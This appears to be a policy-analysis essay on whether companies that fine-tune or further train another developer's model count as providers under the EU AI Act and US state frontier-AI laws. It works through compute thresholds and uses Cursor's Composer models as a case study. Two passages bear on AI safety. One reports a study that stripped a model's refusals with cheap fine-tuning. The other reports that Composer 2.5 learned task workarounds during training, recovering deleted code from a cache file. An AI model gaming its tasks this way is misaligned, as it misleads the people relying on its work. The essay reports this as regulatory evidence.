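A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has limited duties. Its technical documentation only has to cover the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content only have to cover the data it used. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the modifier releases its weights under a free and open-source licence that meets the Commission's conditions, it doesn't need the documentation or the representative.

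The modifier's duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. The April draft stated that the modifier should assess the whole modified model afresh. The final guidelines omit this sentence, but they don't limit the systemic-risk duties to the modification either.

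A company that modifies a model can have duties before the original provider does. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, but the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) concludes that a third party that significantly changes one of these models seems to be covered from 2 August 2025.

### Fine-tuning through the original provider's interface

Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an online interface. The customer uploads examples or, for reinforcement learning, tasks and a way to score the answers. The developer's servers do the training and store the new weights, and the customer pays to use the result. Either company could be described as the one that modified the model.

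The Commission decides case by case who counts as the modifier, and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. If the original provider counts as the modifier, the new training is part of the same model's lifecycle, and the provider remains responsible for it no matter how little compute it used. If the customer counts as the modifier, the one-third criterion applies.

Control is a sensible factor because the company that holds the weights can record the operations, test the modified model and withdraw it, while the customer may see only a bill. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a separate AI Office FAQ that similarly makes duties depend on the level of modification and on operational control over the resulting system.

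### Passing 10^25 FLOP below one third

Suppose one company publishes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning on it. The compute used to train inherited weights counts toward a model's cumulative training compute, so the finished model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. But the second company used only 22% of the original compute, so the criterion doesn't indicate that it is a provider, and the first company's own model never reached the threshold.

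Under the April draft, a modifier would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if its own training brought the combined total above 10^25 and it knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original total. The Commission explained that without this rule, nobody would have assessed the modified model, because the original provider had no duty to. The final guidelines drop the rule without explanation.

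| Original model | New training | Final guidelines | April 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 (22%) | Below the criterion | Provider with systemic-risk duties |
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 (38%) | Provider, probably with systemic-risk duties | Provider with systemic-risk duties |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, figure known | 4 × 10^24 (0.8%) | Below the criterion | Provider with systemic-risk duties |
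| 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^22 (5%) | Below the criterion | Provider with ordinary duties |

The second row is marked "probably" because the guidelines discuss systemic-risk duties only for companies that modify a model already classified as having systemic risk. But Article 51 applies to any general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier that has become a provider should be covered once its model's total compute passes that threshold.

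The Commission could still argue that the company in the first row is a provider, because taking a model past 10^25 FLOP significantly changes its systemic risk. This argument would fit the purpose of the Act, but it would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's public assurance that modifiers become providers only above the one-third threshold.

The same gap can arise when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and three companies each add 1.5 × 10^24. Each addition is 25% of the base model's compute and at most 25% of the compute behind the version that company received. The final version has a total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but none of the three companies meets the criterion.

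It also isn't clear which model is the "original" for later companies. If the first company adds 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the second adds 2.3 × 10^24, the second has used about 29% of the compute behind the version it received but 38% of that behind the base model. One argument for comparing it with the base model is that the first company's version arguably isn't a separate model if its changes were too small to make that company a provider.

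A single company could also do all three rounds. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether one modifier's changes add up over time, and advises companies to keep a running total. The rounds in the example would total 75% of the base model's compute. The Commission counts all of an original provider's training on a model together, and it would be odd to let a modifier avoid the criterion by splitting its work.

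Merging raises a further problem. A company that averages the weights of two models, trained separately with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each, creates a model with a cumulative total of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP but uses no training compute itself.

**Responsibility below one third.** When a modifier isn't a provider, neither the Act nor the guidelines state who must keep the modified model compliant. Orrick thinks the guidelines imply that the original provider must, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name or trademark. That exception could be very wide, since companies often give modified models their own names. It also fits awkwardly with the one-third criterion, because renaming a model doesn't change what it can do.

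The original provider would have trouble meeting this responsibility, because modifiers have no duty under the Act to tell it what they have done. Orrick suggests that providers write reporting duties, audit rights and limits on fine-tuning into their contracts. This can work for a closed model with known customers. Providers of open-weight models often don't know who has modified their models, and they could lose the Act's open-source exemptions if their licences restrict modification.

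### Which meaning of training compute applies

The guidelines' criterion for modifiers cites paragraph 115 for the meaning of training compute, but that paragraph covers enforcement. The definition is in paragraph 118, which applies the narrow meaning (direct parameter updates) to models without systemic risk and the cumulative meaning to models with systemic risk.

For reinforcement learning, the outcome can depend on whether all the compute counts or only the updates. The reinforcement learning in the earlier worked example took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, of which 6 × 10^23 went into updates. If a company did the same amount of work on another company's model, originally trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the updates alone would be 20% of the original compute, and all the reinforcement learning together would be 53%.

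The original model in this example has no systemic risk, so the narrow meaning should apply, and the company's modification is under the one-third threshold unless rollouts count as contributing "directly" to updates. If the original model did have systemic risk, the cumulative measure would apply and all rollouts would count, even discarded ones. The most natural reading is that the same measure applies to both the modification and the original model, although the guidelines don't state this. A modifier would then need to know how much compute the original provider used to generate private synthetic data, which is even harder to find out than pre-training compute.

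A company that modifies a model may need the narrow measure to check whether it is a provider, and the cumulative measure to check whether the finished model exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

### Cursor's training on Kimi K2.5

Most modifications with published figures, such as Nvidia's reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 405B, took far less than a third of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek probably used an even smaller share when it fine-tuned Alibaba's and Meta's models on R1's answers. For example, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP needed to pre-train such a model on 15 trillion tokens.

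Cursor is the clearest exception. It released its Composer 2 coding model in March 2026 without mentioning that the model was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. After users found references to Kimi, the Cursor executive Lee Robinson wrote in a post reproduced by Dataconomy that "only ~1/4 of the compute" behind the final model came from the base. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports the same figure. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes the figure as a quarter of the *pretraining*, which is probably a mistake, because Cursor's share included reinforcement learning.

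If a quarter of the compute came from the base model, Cursor used three times as much as the original training (0.75 ÷ 0.25), which is nine times the one-third criterion. The ratio is higher still for Composer 2.5, which Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms was built on the same version of Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* attributes the 85% figure to Cursor, so the figure has a better basis than the DataCamp estimate alone.

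| Model | Share from the base | Cursor's compute relative to the base | Cursor's compute if the base took 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 25% | 300% | 9 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 567% | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |

The absolute figures are much less certain than the ratios. The base figure of 3 × 10^24 FLOP may leave out later work on K2.5. The social media post *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute* (elie, 2026) equates Composer 2.5's training compute to training 200 billion active parameters on 56 trillion tokens. That comes to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the total in the table. If that estimate were right and 15% of the compute came from the base, Kimi K2.5 would have taken about 10^25 FLOP.

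Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives no operation counts for the model's continued pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train it on 47 trillion tokens, about three times as many as 3 × 10^24 FLOP would allow in pre-training. Generating long rollouts could account for part of the 9 × 10^24 FLOP. But Robinson may have been comparing chip time or spending rather than operations.

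Cursor would probably still exceed a third of the base model's compute. If Robinson meant chip-hours, Composer 2 would fall below the criterion only if Cursor's chips performed less than a ninth as many operations per hour as Moonshot's. The narrow meaning of training compute, which counts only updates, matters more. If reinforcement learning made up all of Cursor's training and only 11% of its operations were updates, as in *Divergent Paths*, the updates would equal 33% of the base model's compute, almost exactly at the criterion. Cursor's continued pre-training counts in full and would raise the share. Low chip efficiency and the narrow meaning together could still put Composer 2 under a third, but Composer 2.5 has nearly twice the margin.

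Three companies contributed to Composer 2, but Cursor is the most likely provider. Moonshot stated that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a reinforcement-learning and inference platform run by Fireworks AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Cursor's report, Cursor calculated the parameter updates on its own training cluster and uploaded them after every step, and Fireworks' servers loaded the new weights to generate the next rollouts. Cursor therefore appears to have controlled the weights. If rollouts count at all, Fireworks' operations should count toward Cursor's total, because Fireworks performed them for Cursor.

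Cursor could argue that Composer isn't a general-purpose model. Its co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 "won't help you do your taxes" and can't write poems. The Commission's April draft gave an example in which a model trained only on code might fall outside the category, but the final guidelines omit this example and treat code as a form of text. Composer also started from a general-purpose model, so Cursor would need to show that Composer had lost most of its abilities outside coding.

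If the argument fails and the totals in the table are roughly right, Cursor is the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP and has the systemic-risk duties. Neither Cursor nor the Commission appears to have disclosed whether Cursor sent a notification. The question won't arise for Cursor's next model, which it is training from scratch with SpaceXAI and with ten times as much compute.

### Small modifications with large effects

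The main objection to the one-third criterion is that a modification can greatly change a model's behaviour with almost no compute. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through the company's interface. This cost less than $0.20 and removed much of the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. On a model with 10^11 parameters, ten passes over ten examples of 500 tokens each would take 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the original training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the one-third criterion would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 100 million times higher.

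A small amount of compute can also change a model's capabilities. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 27% to 50%. At peak speed, the chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations in that time, less than a hundred-thousandth of the model's pre-training compute. Much of the ability was probably already in the base model, and another company's model had generated the worked reasoning. But the Commission's test is whether capabilities changed, regardless of where they came from.

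Modifiers can also introduce behaviour that the original provider never saw. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor found that the model had learned to find workarounds for its tasks. In one case, it recovered a deleted part of a program from a leftover cache file instead of working out what the code should do. Orrick warns that fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks, and that failing to update the documentation undermines the Act's transparency aims.

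The Commission mainly wants "the vast majority of developers" to be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* noted that many EU businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models. Many of these businesses could fine-tune one for a few hundred dollars, and even limited documentation could cost more than the training. Someone who removes a model's safeguards to misuse it is also unlikely to file documents with the AI Office.

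Another argument for leaving the original provider responsible for small modifications applies when its model has systemic risk. It is well known that a little fine-tuning can remove safeguards, so the provider can plan for this before it offers fine-tuning or publishes the weights. The argument is weaker for new capabilities, which are harder to predict, and it fails for a model just below 10^25 FLOP, because that model's provider has no duty to assess systemic risk.

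Restoring the April draft's rule on combined compute would deal with that last case and burden few small firms, because few could afford to take a model past 10^25 FLOP. It would also cover the last company in a chain if that company could reasonably be expected to know the running total of compute. It wouldn't help with cheap modifications of a model that stays below the threshold.

Another option is for the modifier to run the same capability and safety tests on the original and modified models, and to become a provider if the results differed by more than a set amount. This would directly measure the changes the guidelines are meant to capture, and would detect the removal of safeguards however little compute it took.

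Composer 2 shows why such a rule would be hard to write. It scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming benchmark. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% when Cursor tested it, but Moonshot had reported 73.0% with its own setup, so the improvement is either 8.6 points or 0.7. On Cursor's private benchmark, the score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. The result would depend heavily on which test the Commission chose and who ran it.

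The Commission's April draft called benchmarks "too immature" to decide which models are general-purpose, though the final guidelines leave open using them for that later. A company can also compare its planned compute with the criterion before training, but it can test the model's behaviour only afterwards. Requiring tests for every fine-tuned model would bring back much of the burden the Commission wanted to avoid. A short safety test, required only when a company modifies and releases a systemic-risk model, would affect far fewer firms and address the most serious part of the objection.

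## When another company modifies a model under United States law

California's and New York's laws don't make clear whether a company that further trains another company's model becomes a frontier developer. That depends on whether the company has to count the original developer's compute as its own. If it does, a company could come under these laws by spending a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning. If it doesn't, two companies could together train a model past 10^26 operations without either having any duties under these laws. No court or regulator appears to have settled the question.

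### Two readings of the definition

Nearly all the duties in both laws fall on frontier developers. Under California's definition, reproduced by Counsel Stack, a person must have trained or started to train a frontier model, and it must be a model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The New York State Senate text uses the same words.

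On a total-compute reading, a company that modifies a model counts all the training behind the finished version, including training done by others. Any company that fine-tunes a model already above 10^26 operations is then a frontier developer. On an own-compute reading, the company counts only the operations it used itself, so it is a frontier developer only if those exceed 10^26.

The best argument for counting total compute comes from a cross-reference: the definition of a frontier developer measures computing power by the specifications for a frontier model. Those specifications include "the original training run" and any later changes that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", and they don't require the preceding model to be the developer's own. On this reading, a company that modifies another company's model must count the original run. A reader made this argument in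 a comment on Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post that took the opposite view.

The own-compute reading relies on the words "the person has used". By definition, a frontier model took more than 10^26 operations to train. If a modifier could count the original developer's operations as its own, everyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically have used enough compute, and the words would add nothing. Courts generally try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect. The own-compute reading doesn't have this problem. Under it, the original run still determines whether the *model* is a frontier model, and a company that does both pre-training and reinforcement learning still has to add the compute from both.

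The total-compute reading also sets no minimum size for the modification. Even a job as small as Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning, which cost under $0.20, would make someone a frontier developer if the model were above 10^26 operations. That is hard to reconcile with the standard the California Department of Technology must apply when it reviews the definition. Under that standard, the definition should cover developers "who are themselves at the frontier". The standard governs recommendations for future changes, but it is good evidence of whom legislators wanted to regulate.

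The own-compute reading therefore fits the text better, but not clearly enough for a large company to safely ignore the other reading. The own-compute reading is weaker in Illinois because the state's definition leaves out "has used, or intends to use".

### What legislators and lawyers have written

The clearest official explanation is in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing shortly before the bill became law. It describes a frontier developer as one that trains a frontier model, or intends to, and has "access to the level of compute required" to reach the threshold. This supports the own-compute reading, because fine-tuning a model takes little compute. But a company can have access to compute without using it, so a cloud company with enormous data centres would meet this description even if it had done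 only light fine-tuning.

Before the bill passed, Out of Control argued that a company with more than $500 million in revenue could avoid becoming a large frontier developer by licensing and customising someone else's model. It predicted that this would become common practice and that California would then try to regulate those companies too.

Law firms' summaries are less useful here because many shorten the definition. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model. That would include a fine-tuner, but only because the summary omits the words in dispute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* shortens the definition in the same way and notes that the model's total is cumulative. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025)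 refers to developers that trained a model "using" more than 10^26 operations, which is closer to the own-compute reading. None of the three discusses a company that modifies someone else's model.

In *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, Cooley advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them, but does not predict whether they are covered.

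In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) says the law seems to require adding the original developer's compute. He warns that counting it could bring in companies far from the law's intended targets, while leaving it out could let developers such as Cursor avoid the law by building on open-weight models. He proposes counting all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. California's Department of Technology can only recommend such a change to the legislature, though Curl writes as if it could make the change itself. New York's new office has broad rulemaking power, according to Cooley, so it may be able to clarify the definition, though not replace it.

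### A small change to a very large model

Suppose a company uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^26 to train. On H100 chips running at half their peak speed and rented for $2 an hour each, the fine-tuning costs about $11,000. It adds about 0.003% to the model's total training compute and uses one ten-thousandth of the legal threshold.

On the own-compute reading, the modifying company has no duties as a frontier developer. The original developer still has duties, which may extend to some of what other people do with its model. Both laws define deploying a model to include making it available for modification, and they define catastrophic risk to include harm to which a developer's deployment materially contributes. A large developer that publishes a model's weights may therefore have to consider foreseeable modifications when it assesses the model's risks.

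Out of Control raises the concern that the original developer would also have to publish a new transparency report whenever an unrelated party substantially modified its model. This is unlikely under the New York State Senate text, which requires a frontier developer to publish the report before or when "deploying" the modified version. "Deploying" most naturally means that the developer itself releases that version. The act also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

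Under the total-compute reading, the company that did the fine-tuning is a frontier developer, and its duties depend heavily on its revenue. If it and its affiliates took in $500 million or less in the previous year, it must report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It may not need to publish a transparency report, because the laws require one only for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. If its revenue was higher, it would also have the duties of a large frontier developer, which include having a safety framework and, in New York, paying a share of the regulator's costs.

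Curl uses Airbnb to show how odd the result could be. The company relies heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, so it might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service, but only if training the Qwen model had itself taken more than 10^26 operations. Training one version, Qwen2.5-72B, took only about 8% of that. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model above 10^26. Fine-tuning may become a more pressing issue as open-weight models grow.

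Airbnb might not be able to find out whether it was covered, because developers don't always disclose their compute. The European Commission gives modifiers a substitute figure to use when they can't learn the original model's compute, but the American state laws don't. This further supports the own-compute reading, under which a company can work out its status from its own records. In its yearly review, California must weigh how easily companies can work out their status, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes.

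### When two companies split the training

The own-compute reading also has a serious weakness. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another company then uses 4 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning on it. The finished model is a frontier model because its training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company used more than 10^26 itself.

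On the total-compute reading, the company that did the reinforcement learning is a frontier developer. On the own-compute reading, neither company is, because the first used 80% of the threshold and the second used 40%. Neither would then have to publish a transparency report or tell the state about a serious incident, whatever its revenue. A single company that did all the same training would have both duties.

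The second company may simply have downloaded the best model it could find, with no intention of avoiding the law. But a corporate group could split the work deliberately, with one subsidiary doing the pre-training and another the reinforcement learning. California combines affiliates' revenue for the $500 million test but has no such rule for their compute. A court might still treat the subsidiaries as one developer if their parent company directed both, though the definition doesn't require the court to do so.

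New York partly addresses this problem by defining "person" to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". Subsidiaries carrying out a shared plan would therefore count as one person that had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. SB 1047, California's earlier frontier AI bill, used the same wording, but the definitions in SB 53 omit it. New York's definition still wouldn't cover a company that downloads published weights without coordinating with the original developer.

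Existing models built this way may still be too small for the gap to matter. Even the higher estimate for Cursor's Composer 2.5, 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP including the base model, is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP below the American threshold.

### SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning

Three earlier American rules explicitly addressed models derived from other models. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. At the rates in the earlier example, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $34 million, so the spending condition would have mattered only if prices had fallen below about 60 cents per chip-hour.

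Legislators had tried other versions. TheZvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, quotes one in which a fine-tuned model stopped counting as a derivative of the original once fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original compute, or 7.5 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 3 × 10^26. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* describes a version with the fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations but no spending condition. TheZvi also wanted the bill to specify that "fine-tuning" included further training in the style of pre-training. The final definition, adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data", was broad enough to include this. It probably covered reinforcement learning too, although some of the additional data then comes from the model itself.

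A company that added 4 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would have been a developer under SB 1047. It isn't one under the current laws if they count only the company's own compute. The 10^22 fine-tune would have been far too small to make the company a developer under SB 1047. In that case, the original developer's safety plan would have had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of later modifications.

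SB 1047 might not have closed the split-training gap. Its fine-tuning rule applied only when the original model was already covered, and a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations was not. The other part of the definition required 10^26 operations, and the company adding 4 × 10^25 hadn't used that many itself.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In the passages of his veto message quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he objected that the bill focused on the largest models, when smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Those passages don't mention fine-tuning. The committee's analysis of SB 53 describes it as much narrower than SB 1047 but doesn't explain why it has no separate threshold for companies that modify another developer's model. One likely reason is that SB 1047 would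 have made developers take steps against misuse of their models by others, so it had to specify when responsibility passed to someone else. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and Latham & Watkins notes that it doesn't impose this kind of downstream liability.

### New York's deleted distillation clause

New York's original RAISE Act covered frontier models and models distilled from them. The distillation clause mattered for new, smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs, because their own training compute could be a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. It didn't affect a company that continued training someone else's weights.

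The definition of a large developer limited the clause's reach. According to Cooley, a company had to have spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total to qualify. The clause would therefore have applied mainly to leading laboratories that distil small models from their own large ones, and to wealthy companies that distil other developers' models.

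New York removed the distillation clause in March 2026. Governor Hochul had signed the original act on the condition that legislators amend it, and Cooley reports that most of the amendments aligned it with California's law. Nothing in Cooley's account suggests that legislators found fault with the clause itself.

Curl had argued a few months earlier that California might need to count the larger model's compute, because otherwise a developer could train a large model and release only a distilled one. Such a developer would still be a frontier developer if it used more than 10^26 operations on the larger model, so it would have to report incidents involving that model and, if its revenue were high enough, assess the risks of using it internally. But the current laws don't require a transparency report for the distilled model. A different company that distils the large model has no duties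 under these laws unless it becomes a frontier developer in some other way.

### The export rule for models built on open weights

The withdrawn 2025 export rule applied to model weights rather than to developers, so exporting the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations generally required a licence, regardless of how many companies had done the training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security rule exempted published weights and most models derived from them. The exemption ended when the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The rule's explanatory part gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, but the regulatory text has 2.5 × 10^25. The rule's 10% figure was part of its separate test for synthetic data.

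The text is unclear on whether the 25% refers to the original model's operations or the finished model's. For an original model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the limit on additional training would be 7.5 × 10^25 in the first case and 10^26 in the second. Additional training that makes up a quarter of the finished total equals a third of the original, so the second reading matches the European Commission's one-third criterion.

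Under either version, the rule covered the split-training example, because the second company added 4 × 10^25 operations, more than the fixed amount and more than a quarter of either total. If the company kept the new weights closed, it would have needed a licence to export them, unless an exception applied or the model was exempt because it was less capable than the best published model.

The bureau exempted smaller changes because people might need to fine-tune open-weight models for beneficial uses. It cited small companies that had built leading translation tools on such models. The exemption disappeared with the rest of the rule. State legislators couldn't simply have copied it, because their laws regulate developers rather than exports.

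The table applies each rule to four cases. For SB 1047 and the export rule, it assumes that the model also meets any cost conditions and that no other exemption applies.

| What the company does | State laws, total compute | State laws, own compute | SB 1047 | RAISE distillation clause | Export rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10^22 to an open-weight model of 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
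| Adds 4 × 10^25 to an open-weight model of 8 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered if the new weights are closed |
| Adds 4 × 10^25 to an open-weight model of 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Trains a small model entirely on private outputs of a closed model of 3 × 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the company meets the spending tests | Covered if the new weights are closed |

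A state could close the split-training gap without covering every fine-tuner by treating a company as a frontier developer if its own training takes a model past 10^26 operations. This would cover the company that adds 4 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 8 × 10^25, but not the one that spends $11,000 on a model already above the threshold. The company would need to know how much compute had already been used to train the model, so the state could limit the rule to companies that knew this or could reasonably be expected to know it, as the European Commission proposed in its April 2025 draft.

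## Whether the counted total still identifies the right models

A law that adds up training compute gives every operation equal weight as evidence of what a model can do. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning gets the same total as one with 1.1 × 10^25 of pre-training alone. Results from reasoning models suggest that the two would have quite different abilities. The first reinforcement-learning operations seem to add far more to a model's abilities than the same number of pre-training operations, and later ones probably add less.

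### What an operation of reinforcement learning is worth

On OpenAI's charts, scores in a mathematics competition rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement-learning compute grew 10,000-fold between an early version of o1 and the finished o3. In Ord's view, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, these gains added almost nothing to total training compute because reinforcement learning started from such a small base. In his example, the last tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pre-training. Epoch AI's rough estimate of how much pre-training the new reasoning methods can replace supports the same conclusion.

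Fine-tuning can take just as little compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. But the gain was narrow. Small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, and compute predicts average performance over many tasks better than performance on any one of them.

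Ord has also made the opposite case, that reinforcement learning teaches a model very little per operation. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares how much information each kind of training provides. In pre-training, the model can check its guess against the right answer at every token. That answer contains at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model can predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, a whole rollout provides at most one bit:

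information per rollout = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the model's chance of success. The result is one bit when p is 50%, but 0.47 bits when p is 90%, because the outcome is then easier to predict. One bit over 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For agents whose rollouts run to a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less.

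He cautions that the figures are upper limits, that a score for partial success could provide more than one bit, and that some bits are much more useful than others. His best guess is that reinforcement learning has worked so well anyway because it makes models very good at the tasks developers train them on, while doing little for other subjects. If he is right, a large reinforcement-learning run is weaker evidence of general ability than a pre-training run of the same size, but it may be stronger evidence of programming skill, which matters more for some risks, such as cyberattacks.

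Average scores can be a poor guide to risk. Preference training took very little compute and raised Tülu 405B's average score only from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues warn that such techniques can greatly improve particular abilities relevant to systemic risk.

Ord's scaling estimates allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of training. He calculates from OpenAI's charts that a model needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to gain as much as it would from 100 times as much compute when answering. Combining this with earlier research, Ord equates a hundredfold increase in pre-training with a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Adding 1% to pre-training would then help about as much as adding 3% to reinforcement learning, so one more operation of reinforcement learning would be worth this many operations of pre-training:

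value ≈ pre-training compute ÷ (3 × reinforcement-learning compute)

| Reinforcement learning so far, relative to pre-training | Value of one more operation, in pre-training operations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 33 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 33% | 1 |
| 100% | 0.33 |

Most developers with published figures used well under a third as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. On these numbers, a simple total gives their reinforcement learning too little weight. If xAI split Grok 4's compute evenly between the two stages, the total gives the last of its reinforcement learning compute about three times too much weight.

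The ratios behind the table are uncertain. Epoch AI objects that Ord read his slopes from a few points on a chart whose original version had no numbers on the compute axis. It also cites a smaller experiment in which an improved training recipe gained more than twice as much as standard GRPO from each increase in compute. Doubling the slope in Ord's estimate would move the break-even point from a third of pre-training compute to two thirds. Counting each operation once is inaccurate but predictable. A legislator could instead weight operations by training stage, but the right weight would fall a hundredfold over the range in the table and change whenever training recipes improved.

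### What a training total leaves out

A finished model can perform much better if it uses more compute for each answer. Ord finds that 100 times as much compute commonly raises a reasoning model's score on hard mathematics tests from about 20% to 80%, with no change to its parameters or training total. His *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a legal threshold could match models above it this way. Many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute, which limits the problem. But OpenAI ran o3 with 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, without reaching such a limit.

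Adding inference compute to the training total wouldn't help identify the right models, because a weak but popular model would pass the threshold once it had answered enough customers. A rule based on compute per answer would work better, but whoever runs the model chooses that amount and can change it at any time. For an open-weight model, that may be someone the developer doesn't know.

Better algorithms cause a slower version of the same problem. If new methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. Newer models can also use fewer tokens to produce answers. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, took OpenAI's o4-mini about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million that December, according to Epoch AI.

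Whether this makes a threshold ineffective depends on the threshold's purpose. A law meant to cover every model with a dangerous ability would have to lower its threshold as methods improve. That may not be necessary if the law is meant to find the first models to reach a new ability, because leading developers have generally used efficiency gains to build larger models instead of spending less. Erben and colleagues favour finding the first models. They would use other rules for older abilities that spread to smaller models, since a lower threshold would also cover many outdated models that pose little risk.

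Distillation also makes compute a weaker guide to a model's abilities, because it separates them from the original training run, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains. However, distilled models may be less capable than they look. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and are often more brittle elsewhere.

More careful counting solves only some of these problems. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute to generate answers. The European annex already covers much of the reuse and expansion by adding the compute used to train inherited weights. No rule for counting training operations can cover the fourth method, because that compute is used after training.

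### Compute as a first filter

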